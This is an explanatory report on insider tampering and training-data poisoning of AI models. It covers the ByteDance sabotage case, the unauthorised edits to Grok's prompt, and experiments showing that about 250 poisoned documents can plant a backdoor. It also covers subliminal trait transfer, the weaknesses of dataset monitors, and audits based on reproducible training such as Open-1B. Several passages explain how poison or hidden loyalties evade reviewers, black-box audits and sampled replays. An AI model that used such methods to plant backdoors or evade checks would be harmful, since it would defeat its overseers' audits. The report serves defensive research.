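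On 30 July 2024 a team member happened to notice that someone had altered one machine's copy of PyTorch, the open-source library the team used for training. According to the login records, only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. Tian told the team leader that he had just wanted to study the code, and the team set the matter aside for the day. The next day another colleague found many suspicious programs in Tian's personal folder, including one named kill.py.

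If this account is right, comparing the software on the machine with the PyTorch release the team thought it was using could have exposed the tampering much earlier, because the two no longer matched. The LlamaGen researchers came close to making such a comparison in the spring, when they downloaded a fresh copy of a public text model that their system relied on. Their problem disappeared, but they did not find out why. Comparing the hashes of the old and new copies would have shown them that the file had been changed.

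Engineers also reran training jobs on other machines, but this was less useful because the faults came and went, so a successful run did not prove that the engineers had fixed anything. The former colleagues also say that one of the alterations made the order of the training data impossible to reproduce. If a team can't reproduce its results even without tampering, it will struggle to recognise sabotage from a result that differs.

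They also allege that Tian passed off PixArt, a publicly available image generator, as the model his project was training. According to the statement, the system colleagues used to test it silently added the word "City" to every request so that the pictures wouldn't match PixArt's own. Testers wondered why buildings kept appearing in the background, but the team worked out the reason only in August, when it reviewed his work after the investigation. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when 凤凰网科技 published them. If this allegation is true, it is the part of the case most like a covert attack, because the model worked and nobody had a reason to check where it came from.

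### The changes to Grok's instructions

At xAI, staff changed a system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives along with a user's question. Editing the prompt immediately changes the model's behaviour but not its weights, so the company can undo the change by restoring the old text. Removing a behaviour that a model has learned in training is much harder.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an xAI employee, formerly of OpenAI, who had made the change without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. xAI removed the instruction.

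At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers users on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who had asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them.

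xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's code review for prompts. VentureBeat reproduces the statement, which does not explain how they got around the review. xAI also didn't say what had happened to the people involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. The company promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, which implies that an employee was responsible, but the public has only xAI's word for that. xAI later blamed the same change when Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews.

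As remedies, xAI said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't skip review, and set up a "24/7 monitoring team" (quoted by Cheddar). It put the prompts on GitHub within days. Outsiders can't see whether it carried out the other two, and they can't confirm that the published prompt is the one Grok actually receives, just as Orion's customers can't check SolarWinds' builds.

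In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies on X. xAI said that an update had left old code active for 16 hours, and that this code made Grok pick up extremist views from the posts it was answering. xAI did not blame a rogue employee, so the incident is a poor test of the new review rule. It reflects worse on the monitoring team, because 16 hours is a long time for such replies to continue in public.

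Publishing the prompts helped a little, because reporters found a recent instruction in the GitHub files telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But xAI did not describe that instruction as unauthorised. Requiring several people to approve changes can stop one employee from acting alone, but it can't stop a change that the approvers want.

### Why hidden cases might stay unknown

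ByteDance's engineers investigated because their training jobs kept failing. xAI had to respond in May because thousands of people could read Grok's answers. The effects were obvious in both cases, although Tian's former colleagues claim that he hid the cause at ByteDance. Someone adding a backdoor to a model would try to keep the training loss and test scores normal so that nobody would have a reason to investigate.

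The May change to Grok would have been much harder to notice if it had affected only questions about South Africa, because users would have seen a chatbot with a strong opinion, which is not unusual. The February change was harder to notice than the May one because an instruction to ignore certain sources only leaves something out of an answer. Users caught it because they could get Grok to show them its instructions in plain English, which would not have revealed a preference in the weights.

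In a third and even more conspicuous insider case, a court did establish the facts. In September 2024 an engineer surnamed Wang at a Beijing technology company logged into an old server cluster and deleted the files of the company's AI games department. The Hong Kong news site 星島頭條 reports in *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) that the deletion ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff stopped it. By then it had erased 89 terabytes and halted the department's model training. Prosecutors concluded that Wang wanted storage space for an acquaintance's model, which he had agreed to run on the company's computers. He was sentenced to five years and ten months and lost his appeal.

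A company can keep even obvious tampering secret. ByteDance had told Tian's university and industry associations about his conduct, but it made no public statement until rumours spread, about two months after it dismissed him. xAI commented publicly when Grok's replies were already in the news. If another developer quietly dismissed someone for a similar offence and nothing leaked, the incident would not appear in any list of known cases.

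The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that staff have made no hidden changes. Suppose it is equally likely that staff across the industry have made three hidden changes or none, and that each change has a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that all three stay hidden is then 0.95³, or about 86%, so hearing nothing lowers the probability that they exist from 50% to only 46%. If each change had an 80% chance of becoming public, as might be true of sabotage that crashes training jobs for months, hearing nothing would lower the probability to less than 1%. These percentages are invented, but the chance of discovery is surely much lower for a backdoor than for a crash.

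None of this makes hidden cases likely. By their own or the prosecutors' account, Tian and Wang both wanted something immediate. One wanted processors for colleagues and the other wanted storage space. Planting a backdoor takes more patience and a different motive, and whoever planted it might wait months to learn whether it survived the rest of training.

Lack of skill is a weaker reason to think there are no hidden cases. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models that escape black-box audits, in which the auditor can only question the model and study its answers. An employee might not need to change the training code if harmful examples in the data could get past reviewers.

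## Experiments on harmful training data that reviewers may miss

A code reviewer reads each change before it enters the program and tries to understand what it does. Reviewers of training data can fail at either step, because harmful documents may be so rare that nobody reads them, or may look harmless even to someone who reads every one. Researchers have tested both possibilities.

### Finding 250 documents among billions

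Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and trained three models for each configuration. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write normally until a trigger phrase appeared, then produce gibberish. This backdoor didn't work with 100 documents. With 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text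 as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the team trained an existing model to switch from English to German and when they fine-tuned a chat model to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the fine-tuning tests, using 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000 made little difference.

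Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, though further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. They also tested only narrow behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that training a hidden loyalty took far more examples than training a simple backdoor.

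Even so, 250 documents would be very hard to find by reading. If 250 of the 3.87 billion documents in the final Olmo 3 mix were poisoned, someone who read a million at random would have about a 6% chance of seeing at least one. (The larger Olmo 3 model is more than twice the size of any in the experiment, so nobody knows whether 250 would be enough.) If 250 of 100,000 post-training examples were poisoned, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it as poisoned.

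Outsiders may already have poisoned a well-known model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get around the model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne's source is an article Pliny co-wrote.

### Using a model to monitor the data

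An AI model can read far more than a person can. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, random samples of 100 transcripts from training sets with different shares of poisoned data. The model rated how concerning each transcript was from 1 to 5, and they counted how many transcripts with the top rating were poisoned.

| Share of training set poisoned | Transcripts with the top rating | Of those, poisoned |
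|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

This is encouraging because one poisoned transcript is enough to start an investigation, and investigators can then search for others like it. Lamerton and Roger call dataset monitoring a primary line of defence.

The counts are small, though, and the monitor gave its top rating to two harmless transcripts in each sample, or about 2% of the harmless ones. At that rate it would flag about 80 million harmless documents in the Olmo 3 mix, and someone would have to find the 250 poisoned ones among them. A stricter monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more poisoned transcripts. This one probably missed some already, since a sample from the first training set would contain about 12 poisoned transcripts on average and only five got the top rating.

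The poisoned transcripts also openly encouraged extreme and harmful acts. The researchers accept that somebody could craft subtler data that evades a monitor entirely.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described data in which neither a person nor a filter would see anything wrong. They called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

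1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love an animal such as the cat, then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They train another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

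The student model often names the teacher model's animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on the student's training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on about 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats. A student trained with LoRA, a common low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, named the cat 87% of the time, compared with only 3% for a student that had all its weights adjusted.

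Nief and colleagues had concluded from a similar contrast that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. In their tests, the effect also largely disappeared when the student's system prompt differed between training and testing. But Feng and colleagues found that students trained without LoRA could also acquire the preference if they had far more data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also produced the effect without LoRA, in a model with 160 million weights. Avoiding LoRA therefore doesn't rule out the effect, although some training settings make it much weaker.

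### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Whatever makes the teacher favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it chooses. Training a student with the same starting weights to imitate those numbers tends to make it more like the teacher in other ways too. This would not be expected in a model with different starting weights.

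Most later tests fit this account. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences about cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters passed some of this skill to a copy of the same base model through answers to unrelated questions. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a student whose teacher lacked the skill.

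Tang and colleagues found that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary, at least in small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of training runs produced a student with a stronger preference than any of the comparison students, and the median gain in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models started from different weights and were trained on their data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

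This makes the method more useful to an insider than to a stranger. An employee may have access to an unreleased model's checkpoints, but someone who posts text on the web normally can't get a copy of the model to generate that text. Developers could also pass on a trait by accident, because they train models on text that their own models generated.

### Looking for traces in the whole dataset

The number lists are an extreme case. In a related method called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and filters remove every answer that refers to the subject it favours. This method can pass preferences between quite different models. Feng and colleagues write that people and AI judges can often spot subtle traces of the preference in this kind of text. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, describe the same research more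 pessimistically, writing that no filter caught the bias reliably, even when it targeted the right subject.

Jürß and Liò therefore examined each dataset as a whole. They used software to turn every answer into numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for a clean model's answers to the same questions, and averaged the differences. Then they searched for the words closest to that average. For one dataset biased towards Catholicism, these included "spirituality" and "religion".

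When the researchers had a clean version of the teacher for comparison, a word related to the hidden subject was among the 20 closest words for 97% of the datasets. When they didn't know which model had written the data, the figure was 57%. A developer checking text from its own model would be in the first situation. But every answer in these datasets came from a biased teacher, and a small amount of such text in a large clean dataset would shift the average much less.

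In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before training a model, what it would learn. A keyword search and an AI judge predicted none of the four biases they tested. Their own method averages the model's internal activity as it reads the data, then adds that average back while the model answers test questions. It predicted that one model would name the panda as its favourite animal 26% of the time, close to the actual 30%. For Ronald Reagan as favourite leader, it predicted 22%, but the actual figure was 98%. It also predicted that the model would choose New York City more often, but training made the model choose it far less often. These datasets, too, were entirely biased.

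A developer could instead try to destroy the signal without finding it, by shuffling numbers or paraphrasing text, but neither method is dependable. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which each removed the effect. However, Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only their frequencies, and in one family of small models this preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer. Jürß and Liò also cite a study in which a bias survived faithful paraphrasing.

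### How far the XZ comparison holds

Like XZ's test files, the number lists are opaque to a reviewer but have a plausible reason to be there. But the XZ files contained a program, which investigators could unpack and study once they became suspicious. No one can extract a preference for cats from a list of numbers, because the list produces that preference only when a suitable model trains on it. The XZ attacker also needed a hidden script to activate the files, while the number lists work with the developer's normal training code. Repeating the training run exactly would give the new model the same preference.

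In both cases, asking how the material was made is more useful than reading it. A complete record of how the number lists were made would include the instruction to love cats, which any reviewer could understand.

### Forethought's proposed contests

The research organisation Forethought has suggested a way to find out which checks would still work against a determined attacker. In its *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the author calls a rough note, a "red team" poisons a model's training data and a "blue team" tries to detect the poisoning. The blue team starts with the best current filters and audits and leaves them unchanged while the red team looks for an attack that gets through. If the red team succeeds, its attack stays fixed while the blue team improves its methods. If the blue team still can't win, the researchers look for the cheapest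 extra security measure that would let it.

The blue team's chances depend on what the company has already done, so the note considers three situations:

- **Plan A:** the company prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audits the finished model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data.
- **Plan B:** the company prevents swaps and audits the model but has no such record.
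- **Plan C:** the company only audits the model. The author suspects that leading developers are in this position now.

The author would put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. Plan B gets the most because companies may have nothing better if very capable AI arrives within a few years, although the author doubts that it would be enough in the end. Under Plan C, an attacker could substitute another model, so better detection of poisoned data would not help.

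The note contains no results. Its main advantage over the published experiments is that the attacker can respond to the checks. The biased datasets examined by Jürß and Liò, and by Wang and colleagues, came from people who were not trying to evade those particular checks, whereas a capable insider who knew about them would try to.

### What a reviewer can certify

A code reviewer can truthfully say that she read every changed line and that, as far as she could tell, the change does what its author claims. She may be wrong, as Collin apparently was about the stray dot in XZ's build files, but her statement covers the whole change. Banerjee and Aarne add that security tools can flag suspicious code changes, whereas poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned.

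Nobody can make the same statement about a pretraining mix. If the records are accurate, a data reviewer can certify where the documents came from, which model and instructions produced any synthetic text, and that she read the filtering code. She can also say what she looked for and how much she read. If she reads 10,000 documents at random and finds none that she recognises as harmful, she can be 95% confident that such documents make up less than about 0.03% of the mix. In a mix the size of Olmo 3's, that could still be more than a million documents, and the estimate does not cover harmful documents that she would not have recognised.

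## Open-1B, a training run that outsiders can repeat exactly

If a developer publishes its training data and code, outsiders can train the model again to check whether it came from that data and code. With ordinary software, this check usually fails even when everyone is honest, because a second run gives slightly different weights and therefore a different hash. In September 2026 Gensyn, a company that makes software for verifying AI computations, released Open-1B, a small language model meant to avoid this problem. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained it so that anyone could repeat a training step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same numbers.

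### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but the order can still change the last ones.

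Training a model involves a huge number of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among thousands of parallel units and then combines their partial results, in a pattern that depends on the type of chip. An ordinary processor might add the same numbers from first to last and get a slightly different total.

Chips also differ in how they calculate *a* × *b* + *c*. Some round after multiplying and again after adding, while others use a fused operation that rounds only once, at the end. Suppose results are rounded to three digits. 1.23 × 1.01 is 1.2423, which rounds to 1.24, so subtracting 1.24 leaves zero. A fused operation subtracts 1.24 from the unrounded 1.2423 and gets 0.0023. The difference is usually much smaller than in this example, but compilers choose between the two methods for speed, and the choice varies by chip.

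Developers use random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the data. They normally give the random-number generator a fixed initial value, called a seed. But an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU each produce a different sequence from the same seed. The order of the data can also depend on how many GPUs are used. With ordinary data-loading software, a run on eight GPUs may group the documents differently from a run on 48.

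Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny difference carries forward and can grow. A single changed bit changes the hash, so an auditor who sees two different hashes can't tell whether rounding or tampering caused the difference.

Many training libraries have a "deterministic" mode, which makes results repeatable on one machine. Hatta cites researchers who went further in 2022 and reproduced seven models exactly by recording random values and replacing the operations that varied. But a run that repeats exactly on one machine may give different results on another. Gensyn's documentation for a related product warns that Nvidia's A100 and H100 GPUs give different results even in PyTorch's deterministic mode. An auditor relying on that mode would need the same type of GPU as the developer and, for a large run, perhaps a cluster with the same layout.

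### How Gensyn fixed the order

Gensyn replaced the standard mathematical operations with its own library, RepOps. On every supported chip, RepOps adds numbers in the same order, even where another order would be faster, and it always multiplies and adds in two separate operations. If one type of chip can't do something, RepOps avoids doing it on the others too. For example, Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes Nvidia's GPUs and ordinary processors do the same.

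RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The thousandth number is therefore the same whether one unit produces the whole sequence or thousands of units produce one number each.

Open-1B needed a rule even for taking an average, because different ways of dividing may give different last digits. For example, an ordinary processor divides by six directly, while Nvidia's software multiplies by a rounded value of one-sixth. Open-1B's software always multiplies.

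Donaghy and colleagues arranged the training data into a single stream before dividing it among the GPUs. The seed (42) and the list of data files determine which source supplies the next document and the order of documents within each source. The software joins the documents and cuts the text into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. The first GPU takes windows 0, 48, 96 and so on when there are 48 GPUs, or windows 0, 8, 16 and so on when there are eight. Each training step covers the same windows in both cases, so someone with a single GPU can work through them one after another.

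The GPUs then combine their results. Each one calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change every weight to reduce the loss on its share of the text. Gensyn used six machines with eight GPUs each. The software adds the eight gradients within each machine in order. It then adds the totals from machines one and two, three and four, and five and six. Finally, it adds the first two of these sums, then the third. A standard communication library would choose an order to suit the cluster, and a single computer could not work out which order it had used.

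At every step, the software hashed the data it had used, the weights, the gradients and the optimizer state. The run took 80,957 steps, and Gensyn published a checkpoint every 100 steps.

### Replaying a step on one device

An auditor can use one device to repeat what 48 GPUs did in a step:

1. She loads the last published checkpoint before that step. If the checkpoint is several steps earlier, she first has to replay the steps in between.
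2. She recreates the step's windows of text from the published data and the seed.
3. Her device does the first GPU's work, which for most of the run was six batches of four windows, then the second GPU's, and so on up to the 48th.
4. The audit software adds the gradients in the cluster's order. It adds each pair as soon as both halves are ready, so it never has to hold all 48 gradients in memory.
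5. The software adjusts the weights and hashes the result. If the hash matches the one Gensyn published, the step followed from the declared data, code and settings.

The software runs on Nvidia GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors, but replaying the training is slow because a typical step covered 4.7 million tokens. At the speed Gensyn measured, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes per step, about a day for the 100 steps between two checkpoints, and about 2.4 years for the whole run.

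Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check a few steps each. If the volunteers together cover every step and all the hashes match, they will have confirmed the whole run. A research institute could also repeat the whole run on a similar cluster. Using 48 GPUs for the 29.5 days that Gensyn needed would cost about $68,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assumed for Olmo 3.

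### What exact repetition cost

Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues also ran the same design in ordinary PyTorch to measure how much speed they had given up. They counted the tokens each version processed per second with hashing turned off.

| Machines | Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | Reproducible, 8-bit | Reproducible, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
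| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 23,600 |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 129,100 |

Gensyn trained Open-1B with the 8-bit version, which does most of its heavy calculations with less precise numbers to save time. PyTorch was 6.8 times as fast on one machine and 5.2 times as fast on six. The gap narrowed partly because the slow network between Gensyn's machines slowed PyTorch more. A faster network might have widened it again.

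The comparison understates PyTorch's speed advantage, since PyTorch was using the more precise 16-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers in both, PyTorch was 12.2 times as fast on one machine. Hashing added about six seconds to every step. With hashing on, as in the real run, Gensyn's six machines processed about 169,000 tokens per second, so PyTorch was about 6.7 times as fast. At PyTorch's speed, the 27.8 days of actual training would have taken about four days. Gensyn expects to remove most of the hashing time by hashing on the GPUs.

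Open-1B is also weaker than it could have been. It averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI. Donaghy and colleagues explain that OLMo 2 1B trained on ten times as much text, which wasn't feasible for them at their slower training speed.

That is probably not the whole explanation. When they trained the same design on the same data in the same order, using PyTorch and 16-bit numbers, the final loss was about 0.2 lower. Open-1B's own loss on text kept out of training fell by only 0.12 between 100 billion and 400 billion tokens. The 8-bit numbers therefore seem to have reduced quality by more than the last three-quarters of the run improved it.

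It isn't clear how these costs would change for a much larger model. If the five- to sevenfold slowdown also applied to the larger Olmo 3 model, its estimated $2.75 million in computing would rise to about $14 million to $19 million. A company competing to train far bigger models would be very reluctant to accept such an increase.

### Which backdoors a replay can expose

Donaghy and colleagues claim, correctly in principle, that people can now detect backdoors added with undisclosed data. If an employee had secretly mixed poisoned documents into the text for step 30,000, the documents would have changed the gradient, and so the weights and the hash that Gensyn published. An auditor who replayed the step with the declared data would get a different hash. The hashes would also differ if someone had altered the code on the cluster or edited the weights between two steps. Replaying the affected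 step would therefore expose an attack like SUNSPOT, which changed a source file only while the server was compiling it.

If the employee instead adds the poisoned documents to the published dataset, every auditor will train on the same poison and get a matching hash. Open-1B is within the range of sizes that Souly and colleagues tested, so about 250 poisoned documents might well have been enough for a simple backdoor. Someone who read a million of the dataset's 332 million documents at random would have about a 53% chance of seeing at least one of the 250, and would still have to recognise it as poisoned.

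Such an attack would not require an employee either. Gensyn took all its data from four public collections, and about 80% of the text came from the web. It relied mainly on the filters that the people who compiled those collections had already applied.

An auditor can be certain which documents the model trained on and may still not know what it learned from them, as the experiments with lists of numbers showed. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

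An accidental bug in an earlier attempt at the run shows the same limit. The code wrongly set part of the gradient to zero, and after about 116 billion tokens the gradients began to grow steadily. Anyone who replayed that attempt with the same code would have reproduced the bug. The team discovered the bug because training was behaving strangely.

Exact repetition would be more useful once somebody had found a poisoned document. Because the order of the data is fixed, investigators could find the step at which the model trained on the document. They could then leave it out and retrain from the last checkpoint before that step, and any change they saw would not be due to rounding.

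### Trusting the audit software

Donaghy and colleagues released Open-1B's training code and the audit program, but they describe RepOps, which does the arithmetic, as "proprietary". Gensyn's product for running finished models also uses RepOps. According to the company's documentation, users of that product download closed components from Gensyn's servers and must accept its licence.

An auditor who can't read or rebuild RepOps has to trust Gensyn about what it does. If someone at the company had hidden a change in the library, it could affect the original run and every replay in the same way, so all the hashes would match. Thompson's compiler worked similarly, adding the same secret password to every copy of Unix's login program it built. Using a Mac as well as an Nvidia GPU would add little protection, because Gensyn wrote the software for both. Adding more volunteers wouldn't help either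 if they all used the same copy of RepOps.

A tampered audit program might also report a match when there was none. The auditor could guard against that fairly easily by computing the hashes with her own tool. Guarding against a tampered RepOps would take much more work, because an independent team would have to write a second library that followed the same rules for every operation. If the two libraries then produced identical weights, an attacker would have needed to hide the same change in both.

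Auditors also need the right version of RepOps. One update to Gensyn's product for running models changed the exact result of one operation, and some records from earlier versions no longer pass the product's check. Gensyn tells users to check those records with the old version. If the same thing happened with Open-1B, people could audit the model only while the 2026 version of RepOps remained available.

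Gensyn has a commercial interest in exact repetition. *Verde*, from an earlier Gensyn project, describes RepOps as part of a system for checking work by untrusted suppliers in a market for computing power. In April 2026 the company launched Delphi, where people bet on future events and AI models decide who has won. Its press release (Gensyn, 2026) calls these models "verifiable", and exact repetition lets bettors check a decision. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* shows that Delphi charges a fee on every trade and uses the money to buy back Gensyn's cryptocurrency. This interest doesn't make the results wrong, and the company was frank about how much speed it gave up, but it is a good reason to want independent confirmation.

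No outsider seems to have published a completed audit by early November 2026, but Donaghy and colleagues report a check of their own. Engineering problems interrupted the run, so they completed it in seven parts, each starting from a saved checkpoint. After a restart, the cluster repeated some earlier steps, and the team compared the hashes. This is useful evidence that the cluster could repeat its own work, but not that a volunteer's laptop would get the same result.

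Anthropic was more open with the checking software for FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that anyone can read and reuse the code, including two programs that check the proofs. One of these programs comes with a formal proof that it accepts only the claims it should. But Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its formal proofs and the running code all agree, and somebody has to compare them by hand. FlashProve also covers only the use of a finished model, so it can't replace repeating a training run, and it takes about 72 times the normal computation per GPU.

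### Repeating reinforcement learning

Open-1B went through pretraining only. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model's own answers become part of its training data. To replay a step, an auditor has to reproduce those answers token for token.

Models often fail to give the same output for the same input, even when the software always picks the most likely next token. Hatta describes work from September 2025 by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which traced the problem mainly to batching. A server handles several requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers. The lab wrote operations that give the same result for any number of requests. With these, a model with 8 billion weights gave identical output 1,000 times in a row, with an overhead of about 61.5%.

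The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced this slowdown to about 34%. With another project, slime, they also made entire reinforcement-learning runs repeatable. Both percentages are for generating answers, and Hatta gives no figure for a complete training run. A third project, LLM-42, lets the GPU work at full speed, then checks and redoes only the output that has to be repeatable, so the slowdown depends on how much output needs this.

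Developers may have a reason to adopt such methods even if they don't care about audits. The software that generates a model's answers often calculates slightly differently from the software that trains it, so the model learns from answers slightly different from those it would have given in the training software. According to Hatta, the SGLang team's work removed that mismatch.

Timing can also make a training run hard to repeat exactly. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a system in which Macs in people's homes generate answers with whatever version of the weights they have, and a distant cluster trains on the answers as they arrive. A slow internet connection can therefore change what the model learns next. To replay such a run, an auditor would need a record of which weights produced each answer and when the cluster used it.

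Many models also learn to use tools such as web search. According to Gensyn's documentation, results from outside tools are repeatable only if the developer records them and reuses them in the replay. The record then becomes another declared input. An auditor could check the model's own answers by regenerating them, but if an insider had falsified the recorded text of a web page that has since changed, a replay would reproduce the false version.

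Public projects have less to work with in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) writes that open software for reinforcement learning is immature compared with what the leading companies use, and that very little good training data for it is public. In October 2026, his project, Marin, released Snowball, a model trained on ten trillion tokens, 25 times as many as Open-1B. Feuer says all the information needed to reproduce it is public. That would let others make a similar model, but it would not by itself make the weights match bit for bit.

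### Hatta's seven requirements

Hatta proposes seven requirements for reproducible AI builds, with future systems in mind that might rewrite their own code. Open-1B meets some of them.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Open-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete inputs | The exact data, code, settings, starting weights or seed, saved optimizer states, tools and hardware | Mostly, but RepOps is closed |
| Repeatable training | The same inputs give the same weights, or weights within a stated tolerance | Yes for pretraining, by Gensyn's account |
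| Known tools and hardware | The developer names the exact hardware or supplies software that removes the differences | Yes, through RepOps |
| Outside checking | Independent bodies repeat the training or run the model, and publish hashes | The software exists, but no outside audit is known |
| A log of self-modification | A signed record of every change the system makes to itself | Not applicable |
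| Checks that survive self-modification | The changed system is still repeatable and open to audit | Not applicable |
| Affordable cost | Developers start with small models, and outsiders may check only parts of a run | Yes, for a small model |

Hatta would require at least the first four for AI systems used in government procurement, defence and safety-critical medicine. The sixth is a research goal, since no existing design is known to meet it.

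Allowing a tolerance weakens the second requirement. A tolerance may be unavoidable for very large models, but an attacker could then try to make changes small enough to pass as rounding error.

Hatta accepts that it is unreasonable to expect most developers to make a trillion-weight model fully reproducible at 2026 prices. Strict rules could also favour the largest companies, which can best afford to comply. Hatta therefore proposes starting with small specialised models, having a neutral body do the checks, and letting outsiders rebuild only parts of a training run.

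## Checking a training run without repeating all of it

Repeating all of Open-1B's training on one GPU would take years, and Open-1B is a small model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a run with less work. An auditor can repeat a sample of the steps, or test whether the model has memorized the data it supposedly trained on. Two companies can also each do the training, with a referee using a modest computer to settle any disagreement between them.

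Like a full replay, none of these methods can expose poison in the declared data itself.

### What a random sample can catch

Suppose a training run has *N* steps and someone has altered *m* of them, so that their recorded results don't follow from the declared data, code and settings. An auditor picks *k* steps at random and repeats them. Each step she picks has an *m*/*N* chance of being altered, so her chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)*ᵏ*. The table uses a run of 100,000 steps.

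| Altered steps | Auditor repeats 100 | Auditor repeats 1,000 | Auditor repeats 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Repeating 1% of the run would probably expose someone who had altered hundreds of steps, but it would almost certainly miss a single altered step. To have a 95% chance of catching that one step, the auditor would have to repeat 95% of the run. An insider may need only one alteration, because after he swaps a checkpoint file, every later step follows correctly from the substitute.

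An attacker could also put all the poisoned documents in one training step. For most of Open-1B's training, a step used 1,152 windows of text. Donaghy and colleagues report that the documents averaged 1,356 tokens, so about three fitted in each window. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough for a simple backdoor in earlier experiments would fit easily into one step if they were short. An auditor who repeated 1,000 of Open-1B's 80,957 steps would have about a 1.2% chance of picking that step. If the attacker had put each document in a different step, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of those steps. This calculation doesn't show that a backdoor would take hold if all 250 documents appeared in a single step.

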